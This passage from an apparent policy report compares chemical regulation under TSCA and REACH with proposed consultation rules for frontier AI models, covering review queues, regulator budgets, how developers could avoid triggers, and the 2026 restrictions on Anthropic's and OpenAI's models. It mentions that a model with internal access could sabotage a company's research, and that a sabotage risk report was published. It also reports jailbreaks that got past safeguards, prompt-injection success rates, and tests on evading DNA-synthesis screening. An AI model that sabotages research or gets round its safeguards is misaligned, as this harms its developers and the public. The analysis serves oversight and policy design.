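| Full notices | 446 | 175 | 31 months |
| Exemption applications | 137 | 229 | 7 months |
| All cases | 583 | 404 | 17 months |

For both types, the implied wait is several times the legal limit.

### Why the queue persists

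The EPA mainly blames the 2016 amendments, which it says increased its workload roughly fivefold by requiring a finding on every new chemical instead of about 20% of them. This probably overstates the increase, since reviewers already had to look at the other 80% before dropping them. Valid submissions also fell from 864 in fiscal year 2017 to 404 in 2025.

The amendments also can't explain why the EPA has slowed down since then. It completed 402 reviews of full notices in fiscal year 2019 but only 148 in 2025. Almost all of the drop was in approvals without restrictions, which fell from 267 to 27, while approvals with restrictions rose from 79 to 101. Approvals with restrictions take longer because the EPA has to draft an order and the company has to agree to it. An AI regulator that usually attached conditions would need more staff than one that mostly approved or rejected releases outright.

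A shortage of money is another common explanation for backlogs. The Environmental Law Institute's *TSCA Legislative Action in 2026* describes a broad consensus that the EPA needs adequate funding to carry out the Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Fees to Administer Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) reports that the programme for reviewing chemicals received an average of $59.7 million a year from 2016 to 2022, and $96.4 million in 2025. In 2024 the EPA estimated the annual cost of its main duties under the Act at $146.8 million.

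Fees from companies were supposed to cover up to a quarter of these costs. When the EPA introduced them in 2018, it expected $20 million a year, but from 2019 to 2024 it usually collected between $2.7 million and $5.5 million. The exception was 2021, when a round of reviews of existing chemicals brought in $28.6 million. The EPA now charges $37,000 for a new-chemical notice, with a large discount for small businesses, so 175 notices would raise at most about $6.5 million. Its authority to charge fees expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*).

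Extra funding might not shorten the queue much. The Congressional Research Service warns that it may not speed up complex reviews. The same programme also has to evaluate chemicals already on the market, and a court order requires the EPA to finish ten of those evaluations by the end of 2026. Agency officials have also blamed outdated software for the delays.

Incomplete filings add to the work. When a company sends new information during a review, staff may have to redo part of the risk assessment. From July to October 2025, 53 of the 192 assessments the EPA completed (28%) were rework of this kind.

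The industry puts more of the blame on the reviewers. The American Chemistry Council's *New Chemicals Analysis* calls for reviews based on real-world data instead of "speculative assumptions". The two complaints are compatible, because a company that can't predict which data reviewers will want may file a notice with little data, then send more when it sees that they have made worst-case assumptions.

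### Attempts to shorten the queue

In December 2024 the EPA issued a rule that sets out in more detail what a notice must contain, so that staff spend less time requesting missing information. Beveridge & Diamond thought the rule might reduce delays. Alaska Community Action on Toxics, an environmental health group, has challenged it in a federal appeals court.

In spring 2025 the agency assigned a dedicated team to low-volume exemptions. EPA (2025) reported that the team assessed all 79 waiting applications and 27 others in two months. That raised the pace from 15 assessments a month to 53. The team grouped similar cases, and managers tracked how long assessors took and looked for idle time to cut.

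The gains didn't last. From July to October the EPA completed 13 to 23 exemption assessments a month. Pending exemption applications fell from 137 in April to 107 in July, but returned to 137 by November, after new applications doubled from 18 in September to 36 in October.

The push may also have slowed other reviews. Between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, completed exemption reviews rose from 190 to 248, while completed reviews of full notices fell from 216 to 148. The figures don't prove that the rise caused the fall, but the agency said it had used existing resources, so some of the team's time probably came from other work. The EPA now gives priority to chemicals for data centres under another executive order, and this has the same drawback, because moving some cases up the queue pushes others back.

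The 18 notices that the EPA both received and decided in fiscal year 2025 took under six months on average, compared with multiple years for notices generally. Bergeson & Campbell saw this as a promising sign, but the average excludes all the slow cases because no notice in that group could have taken longer than a year.

Congress has considered changing the process. According to Arnold & Porter's *The Chemical Compound* (2026), both the House and Senate drafts would speed up reviews for certain categories of chemical and limit suspensions. Limiting suspensions would make it harder for the EPA to hide a long wait, but might also force the agency to decide before the company finishes its tests. Both drafts would also renew the fees for about ten years, but with the midterm elections approaching, Congress postponed the amendments and extended the fees for a few months.

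Speeding up reviews can also make them worse, and EPA scientists had already complained of pressure to play down risks. Borst (2026), in *Watchdog warns of safety shortcut in EPA chemical reviews*, reported a similar concern about the agency's new method for finishing overdue reviews of existing rather than new chemicals. A court can also send an approval back to the agency. In August 2026 two organisations sued over the EPA's approval of two new chemicals for making semiconductors, according to Bergeson (2026), in *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*.

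### Chromium trioxide under REACH

REACH authorisation handles fewer and larger files than the EPA does, which makes it a closer match for frontier AI. It has also had long delays. The best-known case involves chromium trioxide, which factories use for chrome plating and which can cause lung cancer.

In 2015 a group of suppliers applied for an authorisation that would also cover their customers across the EU. ECHA's expert committees gave their opinions in 2016, but the Commission didn't decide until December 2020, more than three years after the sunset date of September 2017. The customers kept using the substance in the meantime.

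The European Parliament then challenged the authorisation. In *Parliament v Commission* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice annulled most of it because the Commission had not adequately assessed the risks, but left it in force for up to a year to avoid sudden disruption. Many plating companies applied for their own authorisations, so the same committees had a large number of separate files to review.

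In April 2025, ECHA proposed replacing individual authorisations for chromium trioxide and related compounds with an EU-wide restriction, which would set common limits on workers' exposure and on emissions. The Commission has been preparing a wider revision of REACH since 2020 and has postponed it more than once.

Common limits save time because officials don't have to settle the same questions for every factory. An AI regulator could similarly publish standard conditions for, say, models with advanced biology skills. A developer that accepted them could have a short review, and staff would have more time for developers that wanted different terms.

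### A queue for frontier models

A frontier AI regulator might receive only six to twenty files a year. Each would take a lot of work to review, and the developer would lose much of the model's value if it had to wait long.

Even a small number of files can produce long waits. Suppose the regulator has one team, each review takes an average of 30 days, and files arrive at random. The team can complete about 12.17 reviews a year. If the length of reviews also varies randomly, with many short ones and a few very long ones, the average time from filing to answer is

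1 ÷ (reviews the team can complete in a year − files that arrive in a year)

With six models a year, this gives an average of 0.16 years, or 59 days. The team is free about half the time, but some developers file while it is reviewing another developer's model. With ten models a year, the average rises to 168 days.

| Models a year | Share of time the team is busy | Average wait if review times vary | Average wait if every review takes 30 days |
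|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 36 days | 33 days |
| 6 | 49% | 59 days | 45 days |
| 10 | 82% | 168 days | 99 days |
| 12 | 99% | 6 years | 3 years |

The waits in the last row are long-run averages that a real queue would take many years to reach. They show what happens when a regulator has just enough staff for its expected workload and no slack to catch up after a busy month.

At ten models a year, a second team working from the same queue would cut the average wait from 168 days to 36. Each team would then be idle more than half the time. A regulator needs that spare capacity to answer quickly, though it could look wasteful to whoever sets the budget.

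Real waits could be longer than these. Developers often launch close to their rivals, so files may arrive closer together than they would at random. Repeat reviews would also reduce capacity. If a third of the models needed a second 30-day round because the developer had changed its filters during the review, reviews would average 40 days per model. One team could then complete only about nine a year, and if ten models arrived each year, the queue would keep growing.

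### CAISI's budget and staff

In the United States, the most obvious civilian reviewer is CAISI, but its budget is small. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) describes a fiscal year 2027 request that would raise the budget by about $16 million, to $27 million, and support 34 new AI posts. That implies a current budget of about $11 million, though two think tanks put it at $15 million. The government was still running on temporary funding in early December, so the increase presumably depends on a full-year budget.

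The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan assigns it. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), written for the centre-left think tank Third Way, calls for at least $100 million a year and mandatory review of frontier models before release. It notes that the America First Policy Institute, which is close to Trump, has asked for the same amount.

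The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also told Congress that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding.

Money wouldn't solve all of the centre's problems. It has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) reports that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Experienced reviewers may not want to join an agency in that position, and developers may doubt that its findings are independent.

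Still, a larger budget looks cheap compared with delay. In the earlier example, holding back a model for eight weeks costs $300 million, or about $5.4 million a day. Raising CAISI's budget from $15 million to $100 million would cost about as much as delaying that one model for 16 days. A developer would gain from paying for a second review team if it shortened the wait by even a few weeks.

That is a good argument for charging developers, but the EPA's experience suggests that the charge shouldn't depend on the number of files. A regulator with six files one year and fifteen the next would have an uneven income, and it needs to keep its staff in quiet years. An annual levy on large developers would provide steadier income. The levy should also have no expiry date, so that reviewers' salaries don't depend on Congress passing another temporary extension.

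Sexton also considers having the government license independent organisations, which developers would pay to verify their safety claims. These organisations could probably hire faster than a government agency, and they wouldn't need money from Congress. But Sexton warns that they could approve claims without properly checking them, and that they would find it harder to access classified information. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would still make any decision to restrict a model, so the government would need some reviewers of its own.

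### Whether a residual-risk trigger would cut the load enough

The background example had twenty frontier models in a year, ten with dangerous abilities, and two whose risk stayed high despite their safeguards. One team taking 30 days per review could never keep up with all twenty. A capability threshold would send the team ten models, with an average wait of 168 days, while a residual-risk trigger would send it two, with an average wait of 36 days.

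But the two models that remain are likely to be the hardest to review. If each takes an average of 90 days instead of 30, the average wait for those two is about 178 days, slightly longer than for ten ordinary models. A second team would reduce the wait to about 96 days. The review itself would take about 90 of those days, so further teams would hardly help unless they could split the work of a single review.

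The other developers would still avoid the wait, but the regulator would save less work than it might expect from doing two full reviews instead of ten, because someone has to check the eight models whose developers say safeguards have made them safe enough. If each check took five days, the eight checks would take 40 days, and the two full reviews, at 90 days each, would take 180. The total of 220 days is less than the 300 needed for ten ordinary reviews of 30 days each, but far more than the 60 days that two ordinary reviews would take.

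The trigger also makes the workload less predictable. Suppose someone publishes a jailbreak that works on all eight of the models with good safeguards, just before their planned releases. Residual risk would rise for all eight, and their developers would have to consult the regulator in the same week. If one team did the reviews and each took 30 days, the last developer would wait 240 days for its review to finish. The regulator could not recruit and train enough reviewers in time, but it could prepare by having contracts with outside laboratories whose staff already have clearance and know its methods.

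## How developers can avoid the trigger

A developer that expects a regulator to take months to answer has a reason not to ask. Under a residual-risk trigger, it can often avoid asking without lying outright, for example by treating a new model as a minor update or by assuming its filters work when the evidence is uncertain. Similar tactics are possible under chemicals law.

### When silence pays

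A developer that skips a required consultation saves the cost of the delay. It pays a penalty only if the regulator finds out and can prove that the developer should have consulted. Skipping therefore pays when

cost of delay > chance of detection × penalty

A larger developer than the one in the earlier examples might have a worldwide turnover of $30 billion and lose $10 million for each day of delay. A 30-day consultation would cost it $300 million. According to the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, the GDPR's maximum fine for failing to consult is 2% of turnover for a company this size, which here is $600 million. Consulting would cost half as much as the fine, so a developer that cared only about money would consult only if it thought the chance of detection was above 50%.

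A slow regulator makes the problem worse. If the wait is 45 days, the chance of detection has to exceed 75% to deter the developer. Beyond 60 days, the delay costs more than the fine, so even certain detection would not be enough. A low fine has the same effect, and the Illinois maximum of $1 million for a first violation would hardly matter to this company.

The calculation leaves out lawsuits, lost customers and the harm the model might do. Developers also sometimes give up revenue for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in October that the company had held back its Mythos model for four months (Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*). At $10 million a day, that would cost about $1.2 billion. On 30 November he announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep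 up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But Anthropic keeps control over when its pause ends, which a developer gives up by consulting a regulator.

### Staying below a size limit

REACH requires a company to register a substance at one tonne a year, write a safety report at ten, and provide more data at 100 and 1,000. A company that imports 9.9 tonnes a year avoids the safety report. Because the limits apply to each company separately, two sister companies could each import 0.9 tonnes of a solvent a year and register nothing.

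TSCA's low-volume exemption has a limit of 10,000 kilograms a year, and EPA rules allow 30 days to review an application, compared with 90 for a full notice. A company that could sell 12,000 kilograms might plan for 9,900 to get the shorter review, but the EPA's figures don't show how many companies do this. Many specialty chemicals have low volumes because they have few buyers. The EPA still reviews each exemption application.

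AI developers release frequent updates, so a rule has to define which ones are new enough to count. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released on 28 May, explains that the company's own policy requires it to publish an analysis of a new model's risks only if the model is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already analysed publicly. Anthropic judged Opus 4.8 more capable than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, but less capable than Mythos Preview. It published test results and a shorter update on risk instead of a new full risk report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, makes a similar comparison with Claude Fable 5.

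This approach is sensible, because a regulator gains little from reviewing a weaker model after a stronger one. But an overall comparison can hide an advance in one dangerous skill. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card*, an outside critique, points out that Opus 4.8 beat Mythos Preview on two chemical and biological tests. Anthropic discounted both results, including the one on evading the checks that companies make before synthesising DNA.

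Comparing capabilities also leaves out access. Opus 4.8 was for general release and Mythos Preview was not, so the weaker model could reach more people who might misuse it. Anthropic's system card partly addresses this by considering whether wider release could let the model undermine research at other AI companies or decisions in major governments. None of this shows that Anthropic was trying to avoid scrutiny. But a law should exempt small updates only if the new release has the same safeguards and the same group of users as the old one.

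A developer could also avoid the trigger through a series of small updates if the law compared each model only with the one before. Five updates, each 10% more capable than the last, would produce a model 61% more capable than the original without any single large step. Under its policy, Anthropic avoids this by comparing a new model with models whose risks it has analysed.

### Relying on thin evidence

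A company with little data on its own chemical can borrow data from a similar one. In the earlier solvent example, the risk ratio without a hood was 2.5. If the company replaced its safe level of 2 milligrams with the 10 milligrams set for a similar but milder solvent, the ratio would fall to 0.5 even if the company installed no hood.

GAO documented that American notices contained little evidence, but the motive is less clear. Companies did not have to test before filing, and they may have doubted that sales would cover the cost of testing. The gaps that German researchers found in REACH dossiers could likewise come from carelessness or from honest disagreement about which tests a substance needed.

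An AI developer can lower its estimate of residual risk by giving its safeguards more credit than the tests support. The critique of the Opus 4.8 system card raises this concern about cyberattacks. With safeguards off, the model produced a fully working attack on 8.8% of targets in a Firefox browser test, compared with 1.2% for Opus 4.7. On another test, turning the safeguards on cut the model's score from 78.8% to 1.0%. But according to the critique, the lower score measures how the filters perform in ordinary use, not against someone determined to get past them.

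The same system card has a clearer mismatch on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while it works. According to its summary, Opus 4.8 is somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings, but safeguards close the gap "in practice". Yet according to the critique, when the model was operating a computer and an attacker had 200 attempts, attacks succeeded 57% of the time even with safeguards on, compared with 14.3% for Opus 4.7. The summary may be fair as an average over many settings, and Anthropic published the figure that undermines it, which a company trying to hide the problem would not have done, but a regulator that read only the summary would still have missed the problem.

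Weak tests can also understate what a model can do. Anthropic admits on its policy page that some evaluations in the first year of its policy lacked basic methods for getting the best out of a model, such as prompting it to reason step by step, though it thought the risk of a large underestimate was low. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) describes a different problem. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that normally reports a model's test results, although it had committed to publishing such information. Google may have done all the tests, but outsiders could not check.

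The most serious documented case seems to have been an honest mistake. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on biological filters that were off on its contractor platforms without the company's knowledge. A law that punished only deliberate exaggeration would not have covered this case.

### Describing the use narrowly

A chemical company can describe its plan narrowly, for example by listing only use in sealed equipment. Some of the first orders that the EPA planned under the 2016 law were based only on uses that the agency expected but the company had not proposed. These orders do not show that the companies were dishonest, because a company may have planned only the use it listed.

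An AI developer could avoid the trigger by keeping a model outside the legal meaning of "deployment" or "placing on the market". It could use a powerful model internally for months, or give it to a few hundred business partners and call this a preview. If the consultation duty applied only to public releases, the developer could earn money from the model long before consulting the regulator. Internal use can itself be dangerous, because a model with access to the company's systems could sabotage the company's research, and a dishonest employee could misuse the model.

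Anthropic has used models internally and in limited previews without exempting them from its own policy. It published a system card for Mythos Preview, and its August 2026 risk report covers an unreleased model that it calls Model 2. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) does leave a smaller gap, because it lets a risk report describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. A report can therefore leave out a model that staff started using in the last month. Anthropic says that last-minute changes make it harder to be thorough.

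A trigger tied to individual releases can also miss a danger from a company's research as a whole. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two Anthropic documents from November. In its system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, the company judged that the model had not reached the threshold for dramatically faster AI research. The next day, it stated in a securities filing that the company had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. As Zinner points out, both can be true, but a regulator that saw only the assessment of Mythos 5.2 would have thought the threshold was still some way off.

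### Moving the line

A developer that writes its own threshold can change it as a model approaches. Anthropic's changelog, which gives dates and usually reasons, contains several changes close to a release:

| Date | What Anthropic changed | Release |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2025 | Its security standard stopped covering theft by sophisticated insiders | Claude Opus 4, eight days later |
| 2 April 2026 | Its AI research threshold would require a doubling of AI progress, not of researchers' productivity | Mythos Preview, the same month |
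| 26 May 2026 | Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons became narrower | Claude Opus 4.8, two days later |
| 8 July 2026 | Its AI research threshold excluded steady or slowing progress, even if AI was making progress much faster than it would otherwise be | Claude Opus 5, 16 days later |

The first change looks the most suspicious. Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic released under ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards, and the company relaxed part of that set just beforehand. The old version required protection against all insiders except those who were both highly sophisticated and working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that many people would get dangerous help only if they had access to an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to give them that access than theft by one of a few employees. The argument is coherent but gives little weight to the chance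 that a thief would sell or publish a stolen model. Anthropic wrote in *Activating ASL-3 Protections* that it was still working on defences against more sophisticated insiders. Nothing public shows whether it would have met the old standard on release day.

Anthropic had also dropped a promise before that release. In 2023 it promised to define the next safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the company released Opus 4 without a public definition. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. According to the changelog entry for March 2025, dangerous abilities do not divide naturally into discrete levels, so defining each level in advance would add needless complexity.

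The May 2026 change to the threshold provoked the sharpest disagreement. The old threshold covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as expert-backed teams, obtain weapons far deadlier than any in the past. The new one covers models that can replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. In its system card, Anthropic calls this a clarification and says its earlier arguments that models fell below the old threshold would also apply to the new one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach and therefore weakens the policy.

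Mowshowitz is right about the wording. The change probably made no difference to Opus 4.8, since Anthropic had judged the stronger Mythos Preview to be below the old threshold. But it mattered soon afterwards, because by August Anthropic believed that its models might give significant help but did not meet the new test.

Anthropic's July revision made the threshold harder to meet. The company explained that the threshold was meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI, and that steady progress might continue without speeding up. It was probably not trying to escape the threshold, because four months later it declared the threshold met.

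Timing alone is also weak evidence. Anthropic released at least five models between April and July 2026, so almost any policy change in those months would have come within a few weeks of a release. The cases here involve Anthropic partly because it publishes a changelog. A developer that rewrote its policy without publishing a changelog would attract less criticism.

Competition gives developers another reason to relax a policy. Before February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. It dropped that promise, arguing that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet. According to GovAI, Anthropic kept some commitments that do not depend on what rivals do, including ASL-3 protections for models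 that reach its weapons thresholds.

### Keeping the evidence secret

TSCA lets companies mark parts of a notice as confidential business information, which EPA staff can read but the public generally cannot. AI developers also withhold evidence, and METR has described how much Anthropic redacted from its November assessment. Some secrecy is justified, because a published list of a filter's weak points would help attackers, and rivals could copy a published training method.

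Confidentiality helps a developer avoid consultation when no regulator has the file and outsiders are most likely to notice that the developer should have consulted. Suppose the chance of detection is 60% when outside researchers can see the evidence and 40% when they cannot. The developer with a break-even point of 50% would then profit from avoiding consultation only if it kept the evidence secret. Confidentiality does not stop a regulator that has the file from reading it. Developers could use secrecy to avoid consultation, but none of these cases documents one doing so.

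Anthropic's policy partly limits the problem. When an outside reviewer examines a risk report, the company may withhold only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. The reviewer also comments publicly on whether the redactions in the public version are justified. But since July, the policy has required the company to share the fully unredacted report with only 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic said some information had become too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew.

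### Making avoidance harder

The simplest countermeasure is to require developers to file their assessments even when they find low risk. European data protection regulators rarely see the assessments of organisations that decide not to consult them, so they can't easily tell good safeguards from wishful thinking. Filing creates a dated record that the regulator can compare with later evidence. It also reduces the pressure to reach a particular answer, because the developer has to show its reasoning either way.

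Anthropic has done something similar voluntarily. By February 2026, it found that ruling out that a model had crossed its AI research threshold was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold. A law could require a similar report whenever a developer cannot confidently rule out that its model has crossed a threshold.

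A second trigger that does not depend on the developer's judgement would catch some of the remaining cases. Ayobami proposes full duties for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and case-by-case decisions by the regulator between 10^24 and 10^26. US bank regulators have similar discretion over banks with assets of $100 billion to $250 billion. The discretionary range would reduce the benefit of stopping training just below a limit, but developers inside it would not know in advance whether the rules applied to them.

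Ayobami also proposes that regulators define each risk level with examples of what a model can do, such as automating the work of an entry-level researcher, so that a developer could not rewrite the threshold before a release. Such examples become outdated quickly, so the regulator would have to update them, but the law could hold each model to the threshold in force when its training began. Developers could still correct a bad threshold for their next model.

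Random audits would raise the chance of detecting a wrongly skipped consultation. California's SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and gives government bodies a role in checking them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as combining flexibility with independent accountability, and adds that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. If an audit catches a wrongly skipped consultation 80% of the time, the regulator would have to audit five of every eight releases to reach a 50% chance of detecting one by audits alone.

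Employees can expose a false assessment more easily, because they know which tests failed. If each of 200 people who have read the full file has an independent 0.5% chance of reporting a serious falsehood, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will. With 20 readers, the chance is under 10%. Under its policy, Anthropic lets staff report breaches anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation, and bars non-disparagement agreements that would stop them from raising safety concerns in public. A law should extend these protections to staff at every developer and let them report directly to the regulator, since executives may not want to hear their concerns.

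Finally, the law can lower the cost of consulting the regulator and raise the cost of skipping it. It could give developers who consult a faster review and promise not to fine them over risks they fully disclosed. It could also make a developer that skipped consultation take the model offline for 30 days, which would cost this company another $300 million. The table starts from the same example and uses the EU AI Act's maximum of 3% of turnover for the higher fine.

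| Rule | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 30-day consultation and 2% fine | 50% |
| The same, with a 3% fine | 33% |
| The same, with a 2% fine and 30 days offline | 33% |
| 10-day consultation and 2% fine | 17% |
| 10-day consultation, 3% fine and 30 days offline | 8% |

Under the last rule, the regulator would need to audit only about one release in ten. The faster review accounts for most of this effect, but it is also the hardest part to deliver when staff are short. The promise about fines should cover only risks that the developer described accurately, with the evidence it had at the time. Otherwise, a developer could gain protection by sending in a vague file.

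## Conditions, refusals and appeals after consultation

After reviewing a plan, chemical regulators rarely refuse it outright. They usually attach conditions, and the law determines which companies must follow them and when the conditions come up for review. The US government had no comparable rules when it restricted access to several frontier models in June 2026.

### What a TSCA consent order contains

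A consent order sets out the terms on which the EPA lets a company make a new chemical. In January 2009 DuPont agreed to one for two related chemicals, now known as GenX, which it wanted to use instead of PFOA in making Teflon and similar plastics. DuPont had agreed to phase out PFOA, which breaks down extremely slowly. The EPA suspected that GenX would also persist and might be toxic, because its structure resembled PFOA's.

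DuPont could start production, but it had to capture or recycle 99% of the GenX that would otherwise escape into air and water. It also had to protect its workers from exposure and run further toxicity tests.

The order had a gap because it did not cover by-products. In 2017, people in Wilmington, North Carolina, learned that GenX was in the river that supplies their drinking water. Chemours, which had taken over DuPont's plant upstream, traced the pollution to another process there that produced GenX as a by-product. An order on an AI model could leave a similar gap if it restricted the biology features of the developer's own chatbot but not those of the same model inside other companies' products.

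### Extending the terms to other companies

A consent order binds only the company that signs it. Once that company has started production, the chemical goes on the EPA's inventory, and a competitor could make it without filing a premanufacture notice or accepting any limits.

The EPA can prevent this with a significant new use rule, which typically treats any departure from the order's terms as a new use. Suppose an order requires 99% capture and a competitor plans to capture only 90%. The competitor must then notify the EPA at least 90 days in advance and wait for a review, much as if the chemical were new. The rule doesn't forbid the use, and it can't cover a use that is already under way. Since 2016, the EPA has had 90 days after issuing an order to consider such a rule, and must either start making it or publish its reasons for not doing so.

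A consultation law for AI would need something similar. If a regulator restricted one model's biology features to vetted laboratories while a rival could offer the same abilities to everyone, the developer that consulted would be worse off for it. A laboratory can confirm that two companies' batches of a chemical have the same structure, but to decide whether two models are equivalent, the regulator would need a capability test that both developers accepted.

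### Time limits under REACH

Every REACH authorisation has a review period and normally comes with conditions, such as monitoring workers' exposure. ECHA's committees treat seven years as the normal period. They may recommend twelve if the applicant shows it will need the substance for a long time, or about four if its case is weaker.

A company that wants to continue must submit a review report at least 18 months before the period ends. Rolls-Royce's authorisation for DEHP ran until 2022, so its report would have been due in 2020. A company that reports on time can continue until the Commission decides. The Commission can reopen an authorisation early, for example if a safer substitute appears, and can suspend it if there is a serious and immediate risk.

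Time-limited approval suits safeguards that attackers constantly try to defeat, though a seven-year term would be far too long for a frontier model. A regulator could allow a release for six months, require monthly reports on successful jailbreaks, and make the developer show that its filters still work before renewing the approval. It could reopen the case early if someone published a universal jailbreak, one that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of harmful tasks.

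### The restrictions on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners, who were to use it to defend computer systems.

On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why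 the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

The reason emerged from other sources. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, had found a way past Fable's safeguards. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) summarised the administration's side as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and in his account they turned to export controls only after it refused.

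Anthropic described a much smaller problem. The jailbreak had led Fable to identify some software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same code. The company had also worked with the US and UK governments and private groups to test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

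Lutnick restored access in stages. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign staff, after deciding that appropriate safeguards were in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he could change the list "at any time" and that Fable remained restricted. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", as Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable returned the next day, after 19 days offline.

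By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested the safeguards before and after this change and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The company also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to notify them quickly of serious jailbreaks.

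### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The government intervened earlier with OpenAI's next model. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science, asked the company to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability, and that officials wanted to be sure such models had adequate safeguards.

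OpenAI complied on 26 June. About 20 companies received access, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this kind of process the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, including cyber defenders. The company had rated the model below "Critical" on its cybersecurity scale and had spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks.

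CAISI did more testing while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quoted a source who called this a green light from the government. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

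### The two cases as consultations

| | Fable and Mythos | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What prompted action | A reported way past Fable's safeguards | The model's capability |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Who acted | The commerce secretary, by order | Two White House offices, by request |
| Were safeguards considered? | Yes, including tests by CAISI | Yes, according to Axios' source |
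| Published standard for release | None | None |
| Main condition | A licence for access by foreign nationals | Access only for approved companies |
| Time until general access | 19 days | 13 days |
| Appeal | Only through general procedures and the courts | No order to appeal against |

The Fable case is the closest so far to a residual-risk trigger. Officials already knew that the model was good at hacking, and intervened when they learned that its safeguards might not hold. But the evidence came from an outsider, not from the developer's own assessment. A consultation law could let outside researchers send evidence of failed safeguards to the regulator, which could then require a new assessment. With GPT-5.6, the model's capability prompted the request, and its safeguards seem to have mattered mainly in deciding how long the limits lasted.

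The condition the government imposed on Anthropic did not fit the danger well. Because the government was using export law, the order formally restricted only foreigners, although an American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal could. The order also barred some Anthropic staff who might have helped fix the flaw. An order like the EPA's could have required Anthropic to disable Fable's more advanced cybersecurity features until it had a better filter, and left the rest of the model available.

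Neither company had a published standard to meet, not even one as loose as TSCA's "unreasonable risk" standard. Lutnick referred to "diversion risks" but did not specify how effective a jailbreak had to be before he would restrict a model, or how well a new filter had to work before he would lift the restrictions.

Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little effort they need, and how easily others can find them. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first because other models could do the same things. This is a marginal-risk argument, although Anthropic's risk reports are supposed to state absolute risk. A regulator could adopt these criteria but should itself decide which scores lead to action, since a developer has an interest in making jailbreaks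 of its models look minor.

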